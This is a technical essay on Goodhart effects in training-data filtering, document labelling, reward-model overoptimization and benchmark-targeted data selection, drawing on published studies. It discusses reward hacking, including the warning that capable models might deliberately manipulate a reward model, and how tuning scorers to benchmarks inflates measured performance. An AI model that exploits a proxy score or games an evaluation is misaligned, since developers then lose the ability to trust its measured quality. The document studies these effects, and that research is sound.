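The table has no row for reinforcement learning because its selection strength, measured as KL divergence, has no fixed value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a KL penalty, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A filter's selection strength stays at $\log(1/k)$ however long the developer trains, so the claim that selection strength is capped is right for filtering and for document labels.

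Labels can protect less against Goodhart effects when the model continues a prompt. If $P(\text{good} \mid h)$ is the share of documents beginning with $h$ that are labeled good, then requesting good text after the prompt $h$ applies $\log(1/P(\text{good} \mid h))$ nats of selection. If half the corpus is good, requesting good text without a prompt applies 0.7 nats. But if only one in a thousand documents with a certain rude opening is good, requesting good text after that opening applies 6.9 nats.

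Labeling every segment increases the total selection strength further, because the strengths of the individual selections add up. Suppose a document has 20 sentences and each has a 50% chance of being good, regardless of the earlier sentences. If the developer puts the good label before every sentence, the total is $20 \log 2$, or 13.9 nats, which is stronger selection than picking the best of 60,000 answers. If only a tenth of sentences were good, the total would be 46 nats. Korbak and colleagues supplied the good label only at the start of each sample, so their selection was weaker.

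However, it matters that the 13.9 nats are spread over twenty choices. For example, one document in 100,000 might be a tide table, and the scorer might label every line of it good. Other documents might have 20 sentences, each with a 50% chance of getting the good label.

- If a developer keeps only the documents in which every sentence is good, about one ordinary document in a million survives, along with all the tide tables. Tide tables then make up 91% of the corpus.
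- If a developer asks a perfect model for a good sentence twenty times in a row, the model commits to a tide table in the first sentence or not at all. The first label only doubles the chance, so tide tables make up 0.002% of what it writes.

The filter and the labels have similar selection strengths, at 11.4 and 13.9 nats, but the filter does much worse because it accepts or rejects whole documents after they are written, while each label affects only the next sentence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and this result illustrates the problem. The selection strengths in the table are best compared between methods that pick whole texts by a single score.

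### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

How much harm a given selection strength does depends on the scorer's errors. The simplest case is a score $S = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a document and $X$ is an independent error. Suppose both have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Value and error contribute equally to its spread, so on average half of any high score is value:

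$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\; s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 10% of documents by score average $1.755 \times 1.41 = 2.48$ on the score and 1.24 on the value. The top 1% average 3.77 on the score and 1.88 on the value. With only the regressional effect, a stricter filter widens the gap between score and value from 1.24 to 1.88, which makes the scores more misleading, but the selected documents still get better.

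Some errors are much more extreme than a normal distribution allows. A *heavy-tailed* distribution is one in which very large values are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal curve. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. An error of +5 or more turns up about once in 600 documents, compared with once in 3.5 million for a normal error with the same standard deviation. When $V$ is still normal, the average true value of the documents that survive the filter is:

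| Share kept | Selection strength | Average value, normal errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 3% | 3.5 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.38 | 0.53 |

When the filter keeps the top 10% of documents, the heavy-tailed scorer does as well as the normal one, or slightly better, because most of its errors are small. Once the filter keeps less than about 3%, stricter filtering with the heavy-tailed scorer makes the corpus worse. Most of the highest-scoring documents score that high because of huge errors, which can affect documents of any quality, so their average value falls back towards that of the whole corpus.

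Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about the average value of texts that pass a score threshold as the threshold rises without limit. If the score's error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to the average for all texts. If the error's tail is thin enough and the value has no upper bound, the average rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring texts, so ranking those texts by score would be worse than ordering them at random.

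Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward can prevent the effect in reinforcement learning. Classifier scores are also bounded, since they cannot exceed 1, but this does not protect a filter that keeps a fixed share of the text, because such a filter uses only the order of the scores. If the scores in the heavy-tailed example were squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, the same documents would survive.

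It is less clear whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but the distribution of its rewards for random token strings was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that a model writing it 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

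They take this as evidence that the errors have thin tails, though a reward can look normally distributed even when its error isn't. They also say that the error probably isn't independent of the value, although their theorems on thresholds assume it is. Both problems are worse on the web, because its pages vary far more than a chat model's answers. Earlier sections also described large, consistent errors, such as the toxicity score of 0.97 for a French text about a church bell.

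Toxicity filters usually have the lower selection strengths in the table. A filter that removes a tenth of the corpus has a selection strength of about 0.1 nats, and at that strength heavy tails make little difference. Heavy tails are a greater concern for quality filters that keep only a tenth or a hundredth of the crawl.

### What happens when developers optimise against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in its best-known setting. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the *gold* score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

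The gold score first rose and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for instance, the gold score would peak at 4 nats and be back where it started at 16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, as did those trained on more comparisons in most cases. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing.

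They attribute the part of the shortfall reflected in $\alpha$ to the regressional effect, and the eventual fall mostly to the extremal effect, in which the reward model's score becomes less reliable as answers move away from those it was trained on. They expected no adversarial effect because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their laws may break down once models can do this.

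The best-of-n result is evidence against the claim about imitation. Best-of-n doesn't train the language model. The reward model only picks among answers the language model would have written anyway, as a filter picks among pages people have already written. The gold score still fell when selection was strong enough. A scorer's mistakes can therefore do harm even if no model is rewarded for finding them, provided someone searches through enough text. A developer who keeps the top 1% of a crawl searches a hundred documents for each one kept.

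Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For 1,000 prompts they sampled 600 answers each and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true reward over the starting model is at most

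$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. A law of this shape fitted their experiments well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation, for best-of-n and for a method that shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers.

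One half of this bound applies directly to filtering. If true value has a normal distribution, no selection of strength $K$ can raise its average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A filter that keeps a tenth of the text can therefore raise average value by at most 2.15 standard deviations, however good the scorer is. A perfect scorer would achieve 1.75, and the scorer with normal errors in the example above achieved 1.24.

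Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget $K$ that grows with the logarithm of $pM$, because going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. This advice applies to data filtering only by analogy. Doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.7 nats to the budget, and halving the fraction of text kept increases selection strength by the same amount. So a developer who wants to keep half as much text without more risk of a Goodhart effect might need about twice as many judgements to train the scorer. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on pretraining filters, which are usually trained on labelled documents rather than compared pairs.

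The pattern also appears with *direct alignment algorithms* such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of labelled answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the share of answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own fitted the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), that work found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

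Unlike conditional training, these algorithms push the model away from the worse answer, and nothing stops them from pushing it beyond anything in the data. Conditional training only requires the model to predict text that exists. Still, the result shows that a fixed dataset by itself is not enough protection against Goodhart effects.

### How imitation handles the scorer's mistakes

A model that imitates labelled text learns from mistaken good labels just as it does from deserved ones, so it reproduces the scorer's false negatives and makes them more common. If a kind of text always gets the good label, its share of the output rises by a factor of $1/k$, where $k$ is the keep fraction. In the earlier invented corpus, $k$ was 91%, so polite threats rose only from 1% to 1.1%. With $k$ at 10%, a kind of spam that always gets the good label would rise from 0.1% of the corpus to 1% of what the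 model writes. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and the same spam could become all the model writes. This limit is the strongest point in favour of labelling, but it depends on the keep fraction being large.

For real models, the closest theory comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a decision-making system on recordings of past behaviour without letting it experiment. In *return-conditioned learning*, the system learns to predict the next action from the situation and the recording's total reward (the *return*). To use the system, an operator asks for a high return. Korbak and colleagues point out that conditional training resembles the decision transformer, the best-known version of this method. The situation corresponds to the text so far, the action to the next word and the return to the label.

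Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data, the system's choices follow

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = b(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $b(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded behaviour chose action $a$ in situation $s$, and $g$ is the requested return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for several returns requested at once, which would correspond to asking for text that is both harmless and well written.

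In an invented example, 1% of documents with a certain rude opening are good. After this opening, the next word is "idiot" 20% of the time, and 0.1% of those documents are good. The next word is "sorry" 1% of the time, and half of those documents are good. Given the good label, Bayes' rule gives "idiot" a probability of $0.2 \times 0.001/0.01 = 2\%$ and "sorry" a probability of $0.01 \times 0.5/0.01 = 50\%$. A perfect model given the good label therefore says "sorry" half the time, although people did so only 1% of the time after that opening.

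A real model has to learn those numbers from very few examples. Suppose that one training context in a thousand combines a rude opening with the good label. The model could be wrong by a whole nat in every such context, and its average loss would go up by only 0.001. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise with an upper bound on how much return the trained system loses compared with the ideal one:

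$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

Here $L$ is the training error, $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ measures how far the requested behaviour leads into unfamiliar situations, and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, in any situation, that the recordings end with the requested return. If $\alpha$ drops from 50% to 1%, the bound becomes 50 times looser. It is only an upper bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which a system needs around $10^{H/2}$ recordings to learn the better choice, because a smaller set would almost never include the return that has to be requested.

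The theory therefore predicts that a labelled model is least reliable when someone asks for good text in a context where good text was rare in the training data. Its behaviour also matters most in such contexts, since they include abusive prompts. The theory does not predict whether the model will follow the label, follow the rude words in the prompt instead, or write something unlike either. Korbak and colleagues saw toxicity rise over ten rounds of adversarial prompts, which is consistent with the theory, though other explanations would also fit.

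Asking a model for a score that hardly any text earned can also select for luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between an action that reliably earns slightly less than 1 and a gamble that usually earns 0 and occasionally 1. A system asked for a return of 1 always takes the gamble, because the reliable action never earned exactly 1. The same could happen with labels from a judge whose grades vary between runs. If solid articles always got a 4 out of 5, while erratic ones usually got a 1 and occasionally a 5, a model asked for a 5 would write erratic articles. Asking for a 4 would be better. A scorer that always gives the same text the same score avoids this problem, but its consistent errors remain.

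The counterpart of filtering in this literature is *top-percentage behaviour cloning*, in which developers train only on the recordings with the highest returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive nearly the same bounds for it as for the return-conditioned method. The main difference is that the filtered method learns only from the share it keeps, while the return-conditioned method can also learn from the rest but has to learn a more complicated function. This is a theoretical version of Korbak's argument for keeping the bad text.

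They also found that return-conditioned systems cannot, in general, combine the good parts of different recordings into something better than any of them. For this reason, methods that estimate the value of each action did better in several of their robot and maze tests. This limitation makes labelling relatively safe, because a model that only imitates won't produce new ways to exploit the scorer, but it also prevents the model from producing a kind of good text that nobody has written.

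### What has been tested directly

Gao, Schulman and Hilton listed decision transformers among the methods they had not tried. They also sketched a test that would ask the system for each proxy score in turn and record the gold score it achieves. None of the work described here has run this test on a language model pretrained on labeled text.

The closest direct evidence comes from Nait Saada and colleagues, who found that science accuracy rose and then fell as they tightened a filter based on mathematical web pages. This resembles the experiments on reward models, because science accuracy played no part in the scoring. If accuracy fell because the text had become too specialised, though, the problem would lie as much in the target as in the scorer.

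The evidence on Goodhart effects in labelling is mostly indirect. Korbak and colleagues graded the samples with the same scorers they used for training, so the scorers would miss the same kinds of abuse in the samples as in the training data. The thirteenfold drop in toxicity therefore doesn't show whether the gap between score and target grew. The claim that imitation is safer than reward rests instead on the argument about $1/k$, theory borrowed from robotics and games, and the known failures of reward models under strong optimization.

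A small version of the missing experiment looks feasible. A large judge model would supply the gold scores, and a small classifier trained on its verdicts would sort a corpus into ten labelled bands. A developer could train a 124-million-parameter model, the size Korbak and colleagues used, on the labelled text, then prompt it with each band's label and have the judge score the samples. The same classifier could pick the best of $n$ samples from a model trained without labels, and provide the reward for training a third model by reinforcement learning. Plotting gold score against proxy score for all three methods would avoid the need to compare them by KL divergence. If the labelled model's gold score kept rising up to the top band while the other two peaked and fell, that would support the view that labelling is less prone to Goodhart effects.

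Even then, the judge would only be standing in for people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their work, because an experiment with a gold model measures how far the small scorer departs from the large one, but not how far the large one departs from what people want.

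## Generated text, tuned scorers and self-grading

The case for labelling text instead of rewarding output depends partly on the assumption that people wrote the text without regard to the scorer. But developers now generate training text and keep what scores well, and web publishers use language models to write pages that rank well in search results. Developers also adjust scorers until the resulting models do better on benchmarks, and some then grade a model with the same scorer that selected its data. All of these practices involve optimising against a score, even though the model itself is not rewarded.

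### Text written after the scorer

Suppose a developer has 10,000 thin pages about plumbing, and a quality classifier passes 2% of them. A language model rewrites them all in the style of a textbook, and the classifier passes 60% of the new versions. If the model gets two more attempts at each page that fails, with the same 60% chance each time, about 94% of the pages pass. The filter alone would have kept 200 pages. Rewriting adds about 9,000 more pages but no new facts about plumbing.

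Generating text and keeping only the highest-scoring samples is best-of-n sampling applied to training data. In the previous section, a filter with keep fraction $k$ could make an overrated kind of text at most $1/k$ times as common. That limit depends on the stock of text being fixed, but a language model can keep generating more.

Rewriting can still be worthwhile. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to write improved versions of low-quality web pages that filters had discarded, then mixed them with ordinary web text in equal parts. Performance improved overall. But, as with the plumbing pages, a high score is weaker evidence of quality after rewriting than before.

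A score can also determine how much text a developer generates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) describes Nemotron-CC, a web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Its developers sorted pages into quality tiers, then had a model rephrase the lowest tier once and the highest tier in five styles. If a classifier wrongly puts a page in the top tier, the corpus may contain six versions of it.

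Machine-written text also enters a corpus from the web, even when the developer generates none. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sampled 15 pages from each of 117,069 sites in Common Crawl and used a detector to find sites consisting mostly of machine-written prose. The share of such sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. They dated each site by its earliest sampled page, so these figures seem to describe new sites better than the whole crawl. Over the full sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3%.

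All of these figures are probably too low. In tests, the method wrongly flagged only about 0.12% of human-written sites, but it missed all 67 sites that the researchers made with a commercial website builder in September 2026. It also missed all the test sites they made with several of the newest language models.

He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the machine-written sites, compared with 59.9% of other sites. One advertising account was linked to 18 sites with over 290,000 posts in total, each site covering a narrow subject such as eggs. Another group of 32 sites linked to websites that pay to improve their search rankings. In Bing's results for how-to questions, machine-written sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for other sites, so Bing doesn't seem to demote them much.

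These publishers are optimising for search rankings, which are also scores, though not the ones a pretraining developer uses. Pages built to look like informative articles might do well on both. He and Govindan didn't test quality classifiers, but they counted only pages that had passed the rule-based quality filter used for Dolma. That filter rejects pages for faults such as repetitive text or too many bullet points, which fluent machine-written articles rarely have.

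Some learned classifiers may favour machine-written prose. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project that compared ways of selecting pretraining data, produced a widely used quality classifier whose reference set contains popular explanations from Reddit and synthetic instructions from OpenHermes 2.5. The classifier therefore presumably gives higher scores to text that resembles the writing of the models that produced the synthetic part. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, suggests that the classifier favours a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning. Chatbots often write in this form.

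This evidence is indirect. A proper test would compare the scores of human-written and machine-written pages of the same length on the same subjects.

Some people also publish text intended to spoil training data, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) concludes that developers can't rely on surface-quality filters to keep it out.

### Tuning the scorer on benchmarks

According to Mizrahi and colleagues, the DCLM researchers built their reference set by picking candidate sets by hand, testing them against benchmarks and keeping the combination that worked best. Developers choose rubrics and thresholds in much the same way. Turki and colleagues, for example, used the average rank across a list of benchmarks as their final measure of a filtering strategy. The classifier's nominal target is quality, but its real target is benchmark performance, because developers change the classifier in response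 to benchmark results.

Mizrahi and colleagues made this explicit to see where it leads. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking, has three steps:

1. A small model turns benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
2. Each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions ranks the documents by similarity, and a document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
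3. A small classifier learns to predict which documents are in the top tenth, and the researchers run it over the whole crawl.

They used ten standard benchmarks as the target and, separately, a set of 39 others. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, always on the top tenth of the text. The table shows average scores.

| How the researchers chose the text | The ten benchmarks | The other 39 |
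|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Selecting data for the ten benchmarks gave the best result on those ten and the worst on the other 39. Mizrahi and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law. The ten cover science, trivia, common sense and language understanding. People often treat them as a measure of general ability, but they became a worse measure once the researchers selected data for them.

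The loss was much larger when they targeted a single benchmark. In smaller training runs, models trained on text chosen for its similarity to HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Models trained on text chosen for its similarity to MMLU scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

Leaked test answers don't explain these results. The researchers targeted the benchmarks' practice questions, and targeting the test questions instead hardly changed the average (62.4 against 62.3). The selected text was relevant to the benchmarks but too narrow for other purposes.

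The 39 benchmarks may favor the DCLM classifier, because they come from DCLM's own evaluation suite and the classifier's makers probably used some of them when choosing its reference set. If so, the true drop in score from targeting the ten could be smaller than 2.1 points.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, a 2026 follow-up, ranks documents using a language model's internal activity. It reports an average gain of 4.9% over random selection on the benchmarks it targets. When it targeted several benchmarks at once, the gain over FineWeb-Edu, which was not selected for any particular benchmark, was only 0.6%.

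A classifier tuned on benchmarks can also score the benchmark questions themselves highly. *Gaperon* mixed 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, into 99,965 web documents and scored them all with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, a developer who keeps only the top 5% of documents makes them about twenty times as common in the training data.

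This may have happened to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used the DCLM classifier. The team estimates that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in its training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of these matches are false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, but Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, also scored 5.4 points higher on them than on the others, so the matched questions may be easier.

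*Gaperon*'s own classifier learned from judgements of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it didn't push benchmark questions up the ranking. Models trained on the text it selected scored lower on benchmarks than competitors, though the team lists other possible causes. A developer choosing between the classifiers by benchmark scores would reject this one, but those scores can't show whether it was worse at finding good text or only at finding text that resembles exam questions.

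### How strict a filter should be

The best threshold depends on the computation available, as Nait Saada and colleagues also found for their quality filters. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC as ranked by their method. The strictest filter was best for small training budgets, and looser ones overtook it as the budgets grew. They fitted the best percentage to keep, $F$, as

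$$F(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The formula gives 4% at $10^{20}$ operations and 13% at $10^{22}$. The percentage doubles each time the budget grows sixteenfold.

If the formula held indefinitely, the best percentage would reach 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, less than a tenth of the best estimate in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* for the largest current training runs. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and Mizrahi and colleagues say the curve may bend as it approaches 100%. They also found that the best percentage rises much more slowly when a model of fixed size trains for longer, which is how developers often train models meant for wide use.

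In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would start to beat training on a filtered version at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 25,000 times the figure from the formula.

The two estimates measure different things. Nemotron-CC had already been partly cleaned, so "no filter" there meant keeping all 6.3 trillion tokens of the cleaned data. The larger crawl is raw, and only 28% of it passes a filter for English. Mohri and colleagues also had to train on the unfiltered text repeatedly before it gave better results than the filtered text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens but about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion.

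They also asked what kind of bad text would do lasting harm. Mixing in documents with shuffled words hardly hurt large models, and after enough training it usually helped. They expect harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. To check how common such text is, they had a language model judge web pages related to questions from MMLU. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it.

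That crawl ends before 2023, however, so it contains little AI-written text. Fluent machine-written pages with factual errors are the kind of text Mohri and colleagues expect to do harm, and a classifier that judges style would probably keep them. The case for looser filters is therefore stronger for the old web than for the current one. That case also concerns capability, and a filter loosened to gain accuracy may leave more abuse in the corpus.

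### Grading a model with the scorer that chose its data

Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify to label their training text and again to grade what the models wrote. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Of 1,000 texts written by an ordinary model, 50 are crude abuse and 20 are politely worded threats. A developer filters the training data with a scorer that recognises the abuse but not the threats. The new model writes 5 pieces of abuse and still writes 20 threats. The result depends on who grades it:

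| Grader | Flagged before | Flagged after | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer that filtered the data | 50 | 5 | 10 times |
| A weaker scorer trained on the same comments | 40 | 4 | 10 times |
| Careful readers | 70 | 25 | 2.8 times |
| A scorer that catches half of each kind | 35 | 12.5 | 2.8 times |

Filtering cuts measured toxicity tenfold but doesn't reduce polite threats, which the scorer can't detect. Their share of the toxic texts rises from 29% to 80%. The scorer in the last row misses half of all toxic texts but still gives the right answer, because its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. A mediocre independent grader can therefore measure improvement better than an accurate one that selected the data.

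A *held-out measure* of the target is one that played no part in scoring the data or training the model. Detoxify partly met this standard in Gao and colleagues' web-address experiments, but their toxicity figures and Korbak's still depend on the same newspaper comments and raters. If those raters rarely saw polite threats, or didn't mark them as toxic, neither study would reveal the problem. The human ratings in DeepMind's 2021 filtering study are a better check, though a small one.

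Real scorers have blind spots like the one in the example. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes several in Jigsaw's service. The service systematically misses implicit hate speech that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit, so a developer who sent it whole web pages would have only about the first 80 words of each checked.

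Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 29, researchers used it to filter pretraining data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. Each paper falls into only one category, so these counts don't show how many research teams did both. But they do show that, across the field, one company's scorer was often used for both filtering and evaluation. A model trained on text that Perspective passed could then do well on a benchmark that Perspective had labelled, even where the labels were wrong. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of what it evaluates. Their position paper draws on existing studies and doesn't include an experiment measuring how much using the same scorer for both tasks inflated any result.

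### Toxicity services that change

A commercial scorer can also change between measurements. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 test by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark.

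If a developer scored one model's output in 2021 and its successor's in 2023, part of any improvement could come from changes to the scorer. Similarly, running a 2021 filtering recipe with the same threshold a few years later would select a different corpus.

Researchers won't be able to check these results after Perspective shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and the company won't help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new scorer with Perspective on old text, but they won't be able to score a new model's output with Perspective.

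The alternatives have problems too. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify, but its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it. Guard models let developers write their own definition of harm into the prompt, which helps them account for context but makes two developers' results hard to compare unless both publish their prompts.

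Freezing a scorer makes results comparable over time, but the scorer becomes outdated as slurs and coded language change. A developer could keep the frozen scorer for comparisons and collect new human ratings every year or so to see when its scores stop matching people's judgements. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible.

### Whether to keep a proxy out of training

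If training on a proxy weakens it as a test, a developer might keep some proxies out of the data pipeline and use them only to evaluate finished models, but those proxies would then do nothing to improve the model. Suppose the developer adds the independent scorer in the last table to the filter, and this cuts the threats it recognises tenfold. The model improves, with the number of polite threats falling from 20 to 11, but the scorer now flags only about one of those 11, so it is less useful for checking the model.

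Bayes' rule shows what the choice depends on. Let $A$ mean that a model meets the target and $T$ that it passes the test. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

The first factor on the right is how well the test separates good models from bad ones, and the second is how often training produces good models. Using the proxy in training usually lowers the first and, if the proxy is any good, raises the second. The table uses invented numbers to compare a test held out of training with two cases in which the developer trains on it.

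| | Held out | Trained on, modest benefit | Trained on, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that are good | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Good models that pass | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad models that pass | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of passing models that are good | 69% | 60% | 78% |
| Training runs needed per pass | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

When training on a proxy has only a modest benefit, holding the proxy out as a test gives the developer a better chance that a model that passes is good, but when the benefit is large, training on the proxy is better despite the damage to the test. It is therefore wrong to say that developers should always, or never, train on a proxy they care about.

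The last row is a reason not to hold tests out for large models, since few developers can afford to discard almost three pretraining runs for every one they keep. They can afford to with small models, so they can compare several filters on a held-out test there and use the best one for the large run, provided the results also hold for large models.

But each comparison makes the test less independent. A developer who tries 20 filters and keeps the one with the best held-out result has applied about 2 nats of selection to the choice of filter, by the best-of-n formula in the previous section. If the test is noisy, the winner's score will be too high on average. To evaluate the chosen filter, the developer needs a second held-out measure that was not used to choose it, such as new human ratings of the large model's output.
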